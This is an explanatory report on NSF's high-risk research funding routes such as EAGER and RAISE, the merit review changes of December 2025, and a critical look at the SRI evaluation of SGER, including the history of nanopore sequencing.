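# NSF funding for high-risk research (EAGER, RAISE, Ideas Lab and the Convergence Accelerator) and its use for AI alignment

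## How does NSF normally judge a proposal, and which steps can be skipped?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that funds research and education across science and engineering, mostly through grants to universities. It chooses among proposals by merit review, in which experts in the subject judge each proposal on its intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (how it could benefit society). For an ordinary research grant, most of these experts work outside NSF. Their review is called external review, and review by NSF's own staff is called internal review.

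NSF also has a few funding routes that skip or rearrange external review, so that it can fund ideas too new to have much evidence behind them. EAGER (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) offers small awards for untested ideas. RAISE (Research Advanced by Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering) offers larger awards for projects that cross disciplines. NSF staff can approve either without consulting anyone outside the agency. An Ideas Lab is a workshop of roughly five days at which selected participants form teams and develop projects for funding. The Convergence Accelerator, which NSF began in 2019, funded teams in two competitive phases with training between them. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, might seek funding through these routes.

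### From submission to award

NSF's rules for applicants and grantees are in its Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG). When a proposal arrives, NSF assigns it to a program and checks that it meets the formal requirements. It then goes to a program officer, the NSF scientist who runs the program and recommends awards and declines. The program officer reads the proposal, and usually so do three to ten outside experts, according to *Chapter III*, the part of the PAPPG on review (in an edition slightly older than the current one). The experts may be "ad hoc" reviewers, who each send in a written report, or panelists, who write individual reviews and then meet to discuss a batch of proposals. A program may use either method or both.

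Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer chooses. NSF's *Chapter II*, the part of the PAPPG on preparing proposals, requires the senior researchers on a proposal to list their doctoral advisors and students, as well as their co-authors and collaborators from the past 48 months. This helps the officer spot conflicts of interest.

Reviewers consider five questions under the two criteria: what the project could do for knowledge and for society, how far it explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts", whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to measure success, how well qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs. NSF requires full consideration of both criteria and regards neither as sufficient alone. However, the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, reported in *NSF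 Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) that 61% of the staff who answered its survey gave more weight to intellectual merit, while only about a third weighed the two equally. Nearly all (96%) found it clear how to assess intellectual merit, but little more than half found it clear how to assess broader impacts.

Each reviewer gives a summary rating and written comments. NSF tells applicants in its *FAQ* on transformative research that the comments carry most of the information. If a panel has met, it adds a summary and a recommendation. After the outside experts finish, the program officer weighs their input along with matters that no single reviewer can judge, such as how the project would fit with others NSF already funds. NSF's *Phase II*, an older account of this step archived in 2009, listed the chance of a transformational advance, "with perhaps high risk", and capacity building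 in a promising new area among the officer's considerations.

The officer sends a recommendation to the division director, who heads the group of programs the officer belongs to. Final approval on scientific grounds normally comes at that level, and reaching it can take six months. NSF's grants staff then review the business, financial and policy aspects, generally within another 30 days. Only a Grants and Agreements Officer can commit the government's money. Whatever the outcome, applicants receive the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and the panel summary if there was a panel.

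A program officer recommends proposals with advice from a panel. NSF states that officers have "the responsibility and authority" to recommend proposals that the panel did not place among its best, because their job includes keeping a balanced portfolio. NSF's *Merit Review*, a web page archived in 2016, told applicants that most successful proposals do not get "Excellent" from every reviewer and that NSF encourages its officers to recommend high-risk projects. A program officer who believes in a strange idea can therefore back it through the ordinary process, even against the panel's advice, if the division director agrees.

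EAGER and RAISE remove the stage in which outside reviewers put their doubts in writing and the program officer has to answer them. The discretion that the officer exercises after that stage is also part of the normal process. NSF applies the same two criteria to every type of proposal, including those that only its staff will read, and an award still needs approval above the program officer.

### Are panels too cautious?

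The usual argument for bypassing outside reviewers is that they prefer safe work, and NSF's own procedure shows why they might. NSF looks for reviewers with special knowledge of the subfield, so a proposal that challenges the subfield's assumptions will tend to go to people whose work is built on them. Two of the five questions, on the soundness of the plan and the qualifications of the team, are much easier to answer well for a project that extends earlier results. Interdisciplinary projects have a further difficulty, since each specialist may be competent to judge only a part.

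Limited funding makes these problems worse. NSF acknowledges that its budget forces it to decline a high percentage of proposals that deserve funding. A proposal that one reviewer loves and another distrusts therefore has to compete with proposals that every reviewer thinks are good, and it will probably have a lower average score.

NSF disagrees that merit review is too conservative to fund potentially transformative research (its term for work that could change a field or create a new one). In the FAQ, it calls this a common perception that "does not appear consistent with the experience at NSF". It gives two reasons. Program officers know that such research is a high priority, and NSF expects them to tell reviewers so. They may also recommend proposals that panels ranked lower.

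This is a weak defence of panels. Reviewers may not follow an instruction to value bold ideas, and the officer's power to depart from a ranking is a remedy for cautious panels, so it hardly shows that panels are not cautious. NSF gives no figures on how risky and safe proposals score or on how often officers overrule a panel. It also has no spending target for transformative research that outsiders could compare with its actual spending. NSF even concedes part of the critics' case in its rules for RAISE, which require a project to promise discoveries at disciplinary boundaries that "may not be recognized through traditional review or co-review".

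The critics, however, explain why panels could be biased against risk without measuring whether they are, or by how much. A low score for an untested idea is sometimes correct, because many such ideas do not work. Telling excessive caution from good judgement would require knowing what became of the projects NSF rejected. The National Science Board's review found that a competitive process relying on expert review is the best method for awarding funds, but also that program directors (another name for program officers) "should be empowered" in making decisions and building portfolios.

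### The changes of December 2025

NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memorandum to staff (OD 26-02, dated 1 December), loosened the ordinary review process for reasons that had little to do with risk. A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of unreviewed proposals and cancelled panels, NSF had fewer staff to deal with it, and the agency had to commit as much as possible of its fiscal year 2026 budget by 30 September 2026.

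The main change is to the number of reviews. NSF's internal manual had required at least three for a proposal that needed external review, and a program officer who used fewer had to justify it in writing. The minimum is now two, with no justification needed, and a panel summary does not count toward it. One of the two may be an internal review, but the memorandum allows this only in "rare circumstances", when the officer has asked for outside reviews and could not get two. The internal reviewer must know the subject and have no conflict of interest. That reviewer can be the same program officer who handles the proposal and makes the recommendation, in which case only one of the two reviews comes from outside NSF.

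The memorandum also changed what panels do. Officers could already decline a proposal with poor individual reviews without having the panel discuss it, a practice that NSF calls triage and now strongly encourages. The new policy extends triage to highly rated proposals, so an officer can recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it well enough. Panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the officer has set aside. When a panel does discuss proposals, most of its summaries should be no longer than five sentences.

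These changes help unconventional research in some ways and hurt it in others. A program officer who favours an unusual proposal now needs fewer outside reviews, and if those reviews are good, the panel doesn't discuss the proposal and so can't turn against it. But with two reviews instead of three, a single sceptic writes half of them. A panelist who saw promise in a low-scoring proposal could also once insist that the panel discuss it, whereas now only the program officer can rescue it. Which effect is larger will depend on how program officers use their new freedom, and NSF has published no data on that.

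NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), a supplement to the PAPPG that took effect on 8 December, set out the new minimum for applicants and also raised the ceiling for EAGER awards. Its wording is looser than the memorandum's. The introductory sentence calls for at least two reviewers for each full proposal, "one of which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". But the text inserted into the rulebook requires "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". It omits the word "one" and any mention of rare circumstances. Read literally, it could allow both reviews to be internal.

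That is probably careless drafting, because NSF insisted in the memorandum that external review "will not be replaced or removed", and the supplement's introductory sentence suggests the same. Still, the inserted text is what an applicant can cite, and it does not guarantee even one outside reviewer. However, NSF also directed in the memorandum that funding opportunities meant for external review now advertise both internal and external options, so that officers can choose after the proposals arrive. The change to panel discussion appears only in the memorandum, so an applicant who consulted the PAPPG and its supplement would not learn of it.

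Nine days after the supplement took effect, the National Science Board released the full report of its review. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, by COSSA, a Washington association of social science organisations, noted a conflict: the Board wanted more detailed reviews, especially on broader impacts, just as NSF was cutting panel summaries to a few sentences. The Board also recommended seeking reviewers from a wider range of disciplines, employers and regions, which is harder with two reviewers than with three.

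NSF made no further change to these review rules in the PAPPG during the first eleven months of 2026. The year's one other supplement changed rules on public access to research results, according to the University of Maine's summary, *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. In June NSF published a draft of a larger revision, *Guidance on Financial Assistance*, which is meant to replace the PAPPG. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reported that the draft would send funding recommendations through a review by senior leadership. A federation of biological societies objected, asking that peer review remain the primary basis for awards and that leadership look only at legal eligibility and documented integrity concerns (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*).

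NSF then removed the parts of the draft that anticipated new government-wide grant rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), as van Deelen (2026) reported on 17 November in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. NSF (2026) invited comments on the revised version until 27 November and expects the new guidance to take effect in early 2027. Until then, the PAPPG and its two supplements apply, including the minimum of two reviews.

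### The four mechanisms compared

The limits below for EAGER, RAISE and Ideas Labs come from NSF's current rules on proposal types, and the EAGER ceiling reflects NSF's December 2025 increase. Program officers may seek external reviews of EAGER and RAISE proposals, but must tell the applicant when they do. The Convergence Accelerator was a program with its own solicitations (calls for proposals), not a standing type of proposal.

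| Mechanism | Who reviews | Maximum award | Duration | Open to new proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER | NSF staff; external review optional | $400,000 | Up to two years | Yes, after a program officer approves a short concept outline |
| RAISE | NSF staff; external review optional | $1,000,000 | Up to five years | Yes, after program officers approve a short concept outline |
| Ideas Lab | An expert panel advises at the workshop; program officers, panelists and other outside reviewers, as appropriate, then judge the full proposals | No general ceiling | No general limit | Only when NSF issues a call for participants on a chosen topic |
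| Convergence Accelerator | Competitive selection in two phases | Varied by phase and solicitation | Varied by phase and solicitation | No standing route; NSF took proposals only under solicitations |

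## How is an EAGER award made?

NSF introduced EAGER in January 2009 as one of two successors to SGER (Small Grants for Exploratory Research), which made small awards without outside review. To qualify, an idea must be both untested and "potentially transformative". As examples, the PAPPG's instructions on preparing proposals list a radically different approach, expertise new to the problem, or a novel disciplinary perspective.

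NSF also bars researchers from using EAGER for a project that suits an ordinary proposal, for a planning grant, to collect preliminary data, or to provide services to NSF. The ban on preliminary data is the hardest to apply, because any early test of an idea produces results that the researcher will want to cite in the next application. The ban seems to cover pilot data meant to strengthen a proposal for a conventional project, but not a test of whether an idea works at all.

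The current edition of the PAPPG, 24-1, covers proposals submitted or due since 20 May 2024, according to NSF's page on the guide. NSF planned to publish a new edition in fiscal year 2026 but deferred it to wait for the new government-wide grant rules. NSF (2026) explained in a July presentation that it is now preparing a replacement based on the deferred edition's draft, so some of the draft's wording may still take effect.

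### Permission to apply

A researcher first finds a program officer who works in or near the idea's field. In its FAQ on transformative research, NSF tells people whose project fits no program to contact any officer with related expertise, who can redirect them or discuss the idea with colleagues.

The researcher must then send NSF a concept outline, a short summary that lets officers judge whether the idea suits EAGER before anyone writes a full proposal. According to *Chapter I* of NSF's PAPPG, which covers the steps before submission, an outline contains a title, the proposal type, the researchers' names, the NSF units that might be interested, keywords, and brief explanations of the idea and why it fits. The researcher sends it by email or through ProSPCT, an online form. A program officer replies by email to say whether the researcher may submit a full proposal.

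If the answer is yes, the researcher uploads that email with the proposal. NSF will not review the proposal without it. Approval means only that the work is appropriate for EAGER, and NSF can still decline the proposal. But officers have little reason to invite proposals they do not expect to fund, so most unsuccessful ideas probably fail at the outline stage.

NSF's FAQ, however, says that a researcher whom an officer has discouraged still has "the option to submit the proposal as an EAGER" and have the officer review it. Anyone who did this today would probably have the proposal returned without review. The advice was probably correct under the original 2009 rules, which told researchers to contact an officer before applying but did not mention written approval. Those rules appear in NSF's report to Congress, *High-Risk, High-Reward Basic Research*. The FAQ also refers readers to the Grant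 Proposal Guide, NSF's name at that time for its instructions to applicants.

The FAQ also suggests that a researcher whose project spans several disciplines can take it to a different program officer. This advice is still useful because an EAGER needs only one officer's approval, and a second officer may approve a project that the first refused.

### The eight-page proposal

The project description in an EAGER proposal can be up to eight pages, compared with 15 for an ordinary proposal. The proposal's title begins with "EAGER:". The other usual parts, such as the budget and the list of references, are still required, so the total work falls by less than the page limit does.

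The description must also explain why the project does not fit into NSF's existing programs and why it is a good fit for EAGER. This can be awkward, because the officer who reads the explanation usually runs one of those programs. NSF has no agency-wide fund for potentially transformative research, although its divisions may set money aside for it. The researcher therefore has to persuade an officer that the idea is too unusual for the program's normal competition but still worth some of the program's money.

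NSF also accepts exploratory proposals through its regular programs, so novelty alone does not make a project suitable for EAGER. A good case for EAGER would probably explain what an outside panel would want to see, such as pilot results or a proven method, and why nobody can supply it yet.

### Review, decision and renewal

NSF requires only internal review for an EAGER, but the officer may also consult outside experts. In 2009 NSF expected this to happen only "under rare circumstances". The current wording is "in some cases", which gives officers more room to seek outside advice.

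The EAGER rules do not specify how many NSF staff must review a proposal. In December 2025, NSF set a minimum of two reviewers for full proposals "unless excepted". In the FAQ, NSF mentions only a review by the program officer. The same person could therefore approve the outline, review the proposal and recommend the award. The recommendation then goes to the division director and, after that, to NSF's grants staff for the usual approvals.

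If NSF declines an EAGER proposal, the applicant cannot ask for reconsideration, in which NSF re-examines how it handled the proposal. Most other NSF grants allow this. The applicant can only revise the idea and try again, or submit it to a regular program.

Award recipients can request more time without more money, or a supplement, under the same rules as other grantees. To renew the grant, they must submit a renewal proposal, which NSF sends for full external review. EAGER thus postpones external review until the researcher has had up to two years to gather evidence.

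That evidence may be negative or unclear. NSF assures researchers in its FAQ that the failure of a risky project will not jeopardise their future funding, because even good research of this kind may not succeed at first. But NSF also asks reviewers to comment on the quality of an applicant's past work, and reviewers may not always distinguish a sound project that failed from a poor one. A researcher with ambiguous results could face much the same scepticism as before the award.

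### What $400,000 pays for

The limit for a two-year EAGER was $300,000 from 2009 until 8 December 2025, when NSF raised it to $400,000 "in response to NSF community needs", according to the first supplement to the PAPPG. US consumer prices rose by roughly half over that period, so the new limit is worth less than the original was in 2009. The PAPPG's main text on EAGER still gives the old figure, but the supplement takes precedence.

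The limit includes indirect costs, the overhead that a university charges for buildings, administration and other shared services. Universities negotiate their own rates with the government. At a rate of 55% on all direct costs (the costs of the research itself), each dollar of research uses $1.55 of the award, so a $400,000 award leaves about $258,000 for research.

| Award | Overhead at 55% | Left for research | Per year over two years |
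|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (old limit) | $106,000 | $194,000 | $97,000 |
| $400,000 (current limit) | $142,000 | $258,000 | $129,000 |

Suppose a postdoctoral researcher costs $90,000 a year in salary and benefits, and a graduate student $60,000 in stipend, benefits and tuition. The current limit would pay for one postdoc, with $39,000 a year left for computing, travel and perhaps a month of the professor's summer salary, or for two students, with $9,000 left. It would not cover both a postdoc and a student, who would together cost $150,000. Under the old limit, the professor could have hired one postdoc, with $7,000 left, or one student.

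Actual budgets often leave slightly more for research than this, because universities usually exempt tuition and expensive equipment from overhead. If $40,000 of the direct costs were tuition, for example, about $272,000 would be left for research. Not every project will get the maximum, because NSF sets the size of each award to match the scope of the work and the size of grants in similar areas.

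A lower overhead rate, such as 25%, would leave more money for research ($320,000 of a $400,000 award), so an officer who wanted to help a project might be tempted to ask the university to lower its rate. NSF's revised draft of the guidance that will replace the PAPPG would forbid program directors to pressure applicants in this way, according to comments by FASEB (2026), the federation of biological societies that had objected to the first draft.

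### Calls on a chosen theme

NSF can also ask for EAGER proposals on a particular topic, as it has done for AI and society. It does this through a Dear Colleague Letter, a notice that invites proposals under existing rules. The researcher still needs permission to apply and still writes a short proposal, but only has to justify the project, because NSF has already decided that the topic deserves attention. NSF can also set deadlines and assign a group of officers to handle the proposals together.

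The NSF 2026 Idea Machine led to a call of this kind. In the summer of 2018, NSF opened a public competition for research questions that the country should pursue in the coming years. Anyone aged 14 or older could enter, according to *NSF advances 25 projects to explore bold ideas for transformative research* (2020), an NSF announcement reposted by the University of California, Santa Cruz. NSF received about 800 entries, some from middle school students. NSF staff, then an internal working group, and finally a panel of outside experts narrowed these to 33 ideas, ranging from "Saving Coral Reef Ecosystems" to "Creating Artificial General Intelligence".

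Seven entries won prizes, four of $26,000 and three of $10,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced*. Van Der Werff reports in *National Science Foundation Funding Forecast* that the winning themes included materials with the properties of living organisms, AI that could model human creativity, and a theory of conscious experience.

The entries were short descriptions and videos, not research plans. To develop them, NSF issued a Dear Colleague Letter inviting proposals for EAGERs, and for conferences costing less than $100,000, on any of the 33 ideas. EAGER applicants had to email a two-page outline by 1 March 2020 showing how their project would extend one or more of the ideas. They also had to set out the project's risks and rewards. Those who received a written invitation had until 15 May to submit a proposal. A team of program directors from different disciplines managed the proposals.

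That September, NSF announced 21 research awards and four conference awards, worth over $6 million in total. The four conferences must have cost less than $400,000 together, so the EAGERs averaged at least $267,000, close to the $300,000 limit at the time. One EAGER paid for a study at Santa Cruz of the evolution and diversity of the human brain. The announcement came about six and a half months after the deadline for outlines. An ordinary proposal can take six months to get a decision, so this call does not seem to have been any faster, although the COVID-19 pandemic may have slowed it.

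This process involved more people than an ordinary EAGER does. Outside experts helped choose the themes, though NSF did not have to consult any about individual projects. The competition also let far more people suggest a subject, and a high school student could win a prize. It did not change who could receive a grant, because only an eligible institution could submit an EAGER proposal. NSF did not reserve the EAGERs for entrants.

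### Favouritism and access

Without written reviews from outside NSF, the division director has no outside opinion to compare with the program officer's recommendation, and an unsuccessful applicant learns only what NSF staff thought. Critics of officer discretion worry that officers can then more easily favour people they know, leaving other applicants less likely to have their ideas considered.

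Even an honest officer could show favouritism by repeatedly choosing people from a small circle. An untested idea comes with little evidence, so the officer has to rely more on the proposer's reputation, and officers find it easier to trust someone they have funded before or met at conferences.

Some researchers are at a disadvantage before an officer considers their idea. Those with experienced colleagues are more likely to learn that EAGER exists, which officer to approach and how to describe an idea so that it appeals to NSF, while newcomers may have nobody to ask. Unaffiliated people cannot apply, because NSF does not fund them directly. NSF also discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals.

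Outsiders would also find it hard to detect unfair treatment. When an officer turns down an outline, the researcher does not submit a full proposal, so the refusal does not lower the success rate of EAGER proposals. A high success rate could mean either that officers are generous or that they turn most people away early. NSF's rules for EAGER do not require it to publish how many outlines it receives or refuses.

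NSF has some safeguards. The division director must approve each award, which is the most direct check on an officer who wants to fund a friend, although the director may have to rely on the officer's account of the science. Applicants must still list their recent collaborators, which could reveal a connection with the officer. The caps on money and time limit the harm from a bad choice, and nobody can renew an EAGER without external review. Every award has "EAGER:" in its title, so outsiders can find out who has received one.

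These measures do more to prevent favouritism than to improve access. ProSPCT may improve access a little, because researchers can use it to submit an outline without knowing an officer, and it tracks the status of each submission. But researchers can also email outlines, so those with good contacts can still go straight to an officer they know.

Under the revised draft of the new guidance, each funding recommendation would go to a "supervisory senior scientist" from the program's leadership, according to FASEB, which welcomed the provision. This could make it harder for one officer to act alone, but it would not bring in an outside opinion, and an applicant would still depend on people within the same part of NSF.

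Ordinary review has some of the same weaknesses. The program officer chooses the reviewers, who know the applicants' names and may be their friends or rivals. Its main advantage is that applicants have to persuade several people, at least some of whom do not work for NSF. A study could help measure how much fairness EAGER gives up by comparing its recipients with people who received regular grants from the same programs, looking at their institutions, earlier NSF funding and connections to the officers. Outsiders could do much of this with public award records, but only NSF could say whose outlines its officers refused.

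## Did small grants made without outside reviewers pay off?

The main evidence comes from SGER, the forerunner of EAGER. NSF hired SRI International, a non-profit research company, to evaluate SGER between 2007 and 2009. Wagner and Alexander, who led the study, reported in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* (2013) that more than 10% of SGER projects had led to transformative results. They thought this was too many for a program meant to take risks.

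### From an engineering pilot to EAGER

In 1980 an NSF task force named two obstacles to risky research. Reviewers were conservative, and program officers did not like to fund a likely failure when tight budgets forced them to reject proposals that would probably succeed. The task force wanted officers to use more discretion, but NSF adopted none of its recommendations at the time, as the agency's historian recounted in Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation* (2013).

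NSF's Engineering Directorate was the first to let its officers fund new ideas without peer review, in a pilot called Expedited Awards for Novel Research. Wagner and Alexander date the pilot to 1987, and NSF's historian dates it to the mid-1980s. In 1989 NSF's director, Erich Bloch, asked for an evaluation. A brief assessment concluded that peer reviewers would not have looked favourably on the projects, often because the ideas were too undeveloped or untested. An outside panel recommended extending the method to all of NSF, and Bloch authorised SGER from fiscal year 1990. He hoped it would reduce paperwork, speed up decisions and attract people who would not otherwise propose risky work to NSF.

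An SGER required a proposal of a few pages and approval from NSF staff. Most applicants talked to the program officer first. An officer could also suggest an SGER to someone whose regular proposal had been rejected but had one promising part. NSF made 4,972 awards worth $284 million, or about $57,000 each, although Wagner and Alexander give the average as $54,000.

They note that most awards were below the maximum, which they say was originally $200,000 and later raised to $400,000. But *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, an early news report on SGER by Seiken, gave the limit as $50,000. If Seiken was right, many of the small early awards were as large as an officer could make them.

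SGER also paid for urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster. In January 2009, NSF moved the untested ideas to EAGER and the urgent work to RAPID (Grants for Rapid Response Research). At first, RAPID awards could be up to $200,000 for one year, according to NSF's *GPG Summary of Significant Changes*.

SRI meant to judge only the exploratory projects, so the share of awards that went to urgent ones matters. Wagner and Alexander put that share below 5% in every year, but they also found 220 grants with "Katrina" in the title, and the hurricane struck in August 2005. Even if NSF had spread those grants evenly over two years, it would have needed to make more than 2,200 SGERs a year to keep them below 5%, and it made fewer than 5,000 over the whole program. The 220 grants are about 4% of that total, so Wagner and Alexander may have mistaken a share of all awards for a yearly share.

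### What the grantees reported

SRI interviewed 20 NSF program managers, surveyed researchers online in spring 2008, and analysed publications, citations and patents. The study cost about $560,000, according to the *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* that NSF filed to get permission for the survey.

Wagner and Alexander say that SRI sent the survey to more than 4,000 grantees and that 80% responded, which is an excellent rate. But NSF counted only 3,778 people who had received an SGER from 1990 to 2007. It counted another 580 who had applied between 2002 and 2007 and never received one, so the figure of "more than 4,000" probably combines the two groups.

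One aim was to find out whether SGER funded ideas that a panel would have rejected. A quarter of the grantees said fear of a panel's reaction had been "extremely important" in their decision to apply. They thought reviewers would find the idea too risky, too new to understand, too controversial, or contrary to accepted thinking. Wagner and Alexander put this group at "over 1,000, or 25%", but 80% of 3,778 is about 3,000 people, and a quarter of that is about 750, so either the number is too high or the percentage is too low.

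The answers show that some researchers used SGER to avoid panels, as NSF intended, but not that the panels would have rejected their ideas. Each question, as worded in SRI International's *Survey Instruments*, also combined ideas that reviewers "might have" disliked with ideas they had already disliked. SRI separately asked researchers whether NSF had declined a regular proposal on the same topic before they applied for an SGER. The number who said yes would be much better evidence because it would count actual rejections, but Wagner and Alexander do not report it.

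Grantees could also choose more practical reasons for applying, such as a short application, a quick decision, or a project that needed little money. Wagner and Alexander do not say how many did. If these reasons were common, much of the research SGER funded may have been ordinary work that was small or urgent.

Two thirds of respondents had based a regular proposal on their results, or planned to. About 17% of this group had not yet submitted one. Among those known to have applied, 73% had won a grant, 18% had been unsuccessful and 9% were still waiting. If the other 83% of the group had all applied, about 40% of all respondents won a grant that built on their SGER.

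The 73% isn't directly comparable with NSF's usual success rate, which was below about 25% for reviewed proposals in fiscal year 2005. NSF's rate is the share of proposals that win, whereas SRI asked whether any of a researcher's follow-on proposals had won, from any funder, at any time since the SGER, a period of more than 15 years for some people. Someone with a 25% chance each time would have a 68% chance of at least one grant after four applications and a 76% chance after five. The survey result is therefore about what one would expect from persistent researchers with average proposals. It still shows that many SGER projects led to work that outside reviewers were later willing to support.

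The grants also produced tools. Of the respondents, 53% reported developing a new technique, research tool or instrument, and 25% reported modifying an existing one. Several grantees also mentioned proving that an idea could not work, which can save other people from trying it. SRI had expected the grants to train students as well, but they mostly did not, because there was too little time to recruit students and finish the research.

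### Where the 10% comes from

Before the study, the SRI team expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. SGER did roughly as well as the team had predicted if "transformative" means significant, and ten times better if it means spectacular. In one passage, Wagner and Alexander seem to mean spectacular, because they describe the successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry".

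Ten percent of 4,972 awards is almost 500, and it is hard to believe that they led to 500 new fields of science in 16 years. Wagner and Alexander describe five cases in detail and do not explain how they counted the rest. The figure may come partly from a survey question about whether the grantee's idea had "resulted in anything transformative", including through later work by other people. Grantees could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe, not sure". Most researchers would find it easy to think well of their idea if other people had taken it up, and they could count those people's achievements too.

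The 3% benchmark is also doubtful. Wagner and Alexander say that a 2007 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended expecting about 3% of research projects to have transformative results. They do not list the report in their references. In the National Academies' *Investing in High-Risk and Breakthrough Research*, however, 3% is the share of federal research budgets that agencies could move into high-risk grants. If the number came from there, Wagner and Alexander compared a success rate with a share of spending.

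The five cases cannot support the 10% either, because SRI looked for successes. Its analysts started with projects that grantees or program officers had described as likely to be transformative, and preferred those from before 2002 because their importance would be clearer. They then checked the claims against citations and other documents. This method can show that SGER sometimes funded important work, but not how often.

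Besides nanopore sequencing, the cases were computing with DNA, how genes affect honeybee behaviour, virtual reality as a tool for social psychology, and a microscope technique for watching molecules cross cell membranes. The honeybee study is perhaps the best argument for the program. The researcher suspected that gene activity in the brain was linked to behaviour in the colony, but he had no experimental basis for the idea and no access to the technology he needed. He also believed that funders of genome research did not consider the honeybee an acceptable animal to study. He used the SGER to learn the methods, and his work became one of the foundations of sociogenomics, the study of how genes and social behaviour affect each other. The DNA computing grants, by contrast, date from 1996 and 1997, after a 1994 article in *Science* had drawn attention to the field.

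The citation analysis has the same weakness as the choice of cases, because SRI took its random sample only from projects whose grantees had reported that their work was highly cited. Wagner and Alexander list seven papers that other researchers had each cited between 38 and 342 times. They also count citations to the papers that cited these seven, which gives totals of up to 14,063. Such totals grow very quickly, because if a popular review article cites an SGER paper among 200 references, every later citation of the review is added to the SGER paper's total. Nobody can say whether these totals are high without the same count for papers from regular NSF grants.

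### The missing comparison

Judging whether SGER paid off requires knowing what would have happened without it. Wagner and Alexander argue that a controlled study was impossible because there was no control group. NSF had accepted before the survey began that its design could not establish cause and effect.

But SRI did plan to survey the 580 unsuccessful applicants, asking whether they had submitted the same idea for regular review, whether they had won funding, and whether anything transformative had come of it. Wagner and Alexander report no results from this group. The comparison would have been imperfect, since program officers had presumably rejected the weaker ideas, and applicants from as late as 2007 had had little time to achieve anything. Still, the survey could have shown whether researchers with a rejected idea usually gave up or found the money elsewhere.

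SRI also asked grantees whether, without the SGER, they would have pursued the same research, pursued it much later, or not at all. Wagner and Alexander do not report the answers, which would have been the study's most direct evidence of what the money changed, even allowing for bias from grantees' gratitude.

SRI could also have compared SGER grants with regular grants made by the same programs in the same years. IDA, a non-profit that does research for the US government, used a similar design to study a high-risk award at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It compared the recipients' publications, citations, co-authors, range of subjects and later success in winning grants with those of early-career researchers who held standard NIH grants. This design can show whether recipients of a high-risk award do better than researchers with ordinary grants, which SRI's study of SGER could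 not. However, the two groups may differ in ways that the design cannot measure.

### Nanopore sequencing

The best-known success that Wagner and Alexander credit to SGER is nanopore sequencing, a method of reading DNA. A nanopore is a hole about two billionths of a metre wide in a membrane between two salt solutions. A voltage drives charged particles and a single strand of DNA through the hole. DNA's four chemical units, called bases, each block the flow of particles by a slightly different amount, so changes in the electric current can reveal the order of the bases.

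According to Wagner and Alexander, the lead researcher applied for an SGER before anyone had suggested the method in a refereed journal. The idea required knowledge of both chemistry and physics and had little evidence behind it, but the program officer saw that success could make sequencing far faster and cheaper. The researchers built test equipment with scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, and showed that a pore could detect DNA and RNA and measure the length of a strand. Their paper became highly cited, and larger grants followed through ordinary peer review.

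*Three decades of nanopore sequencing* (Deamer, Akeson and Branton, 2016), the inventors' own history, gives a different impression of the timing. They recall that David Deamer sketched the idea in a notebook in June 1989. In late 1993 he visited John Kasianowicz at NIST, who was working with a bacterial protein that forms a suitable pore. They added RNA on one side of a membrane and saw repeated, brief drops in the current. The drops stopped when they reversed the voltage so that it no longer pulled the RNA towards the pore. In February 1994 Deamer returned with Daniel Branton of Harvard, and they found that longer strands blocked the pore for longer.

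The team then tested whether the DNA was going through the pores. Branton's group at Harvard prepared a mixture of single-stranded and double-stranded DNA, and Kasianowicz counted the drops in current as it met the pores. Branton's group then measured how much DNA had reached the other side. Only the single strands had passed through, and their number matched the number of drops. The team published this result in 1996.

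The NSF grant came after at least some of this work. UC Santa Cruz's *From concept to commercialization* (2022) places it shortly after the patent application, by which time the team had already moved genetic material through a pore. NSF recorded an award of $49,999 to Harvard, from August 1996 to July 1998, for research on sequencing DNA with a small channel. This is probably the SGER, because it lasted two years, was one dollar below the limit that Seiken reported, and its summary said the work would cut the time and cost of sequencing by "several orders of magnitude", words that Wagner and Alexander also quote.

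If so, the money arrived in the same year as the famous 1996 paper, more than two years after the first encouraging results and too late to pay for the experiments of 1993 and 1994. The award was also for a channel in an inorganic material, whereas the 1996 paper and the sequencing devices that later went on sale used a protein pore. The grant may have helped a related line of research more than the one that became famous.

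Most of the development came later and cost far more. In 2003 an NIH institute began a program that eventually offered over $50 million for cheaper ways to sequence a human genome, and Deamer and colleagues write that progress then sped up considerably. According to Harvard University (2008), one grant from the institute gave Branton and his Harvard colleagues $6.5 million over four years, which is 130 times the NSF award. Researchers still had to find an enzyme that would slow the DNA down and a pore narrow enough to tell the bases apart, and they first combined the two successfully in 2011. Oxford Nanopore Technologies released its portable sequencer, the MinION, in 2014, and the technology later helped scientists complete the first gapless human genome. The UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute describes the invention as a gradual process with many contributors in universities and industry.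 Deamer and colleagues do not mention the NSF grant in their history.

An early grant can still matter when larger ones come later. Even well-informed scientists doubted that the method would work. Mark Akeson, later one of its main developers, said he did not believe in it at first, and NIH once asked two Nobel laureates whether the laws of physics ruled it out. An NSF panel in the mid-1990s could easily have rejected the idea, and $49,999 would have been useful to a team that did not yet have large grants. But the team already had good results, a patent application and a partner in a federal laboratory, so it might well have continued without the SGER. NIH's reviewers also eventually supported the work, after checking the physics. The case shows that a program officer recognised an important idea early, but it does not show that the idea would have been abandoned without the officer's support.

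### Were the program officers too cautious?

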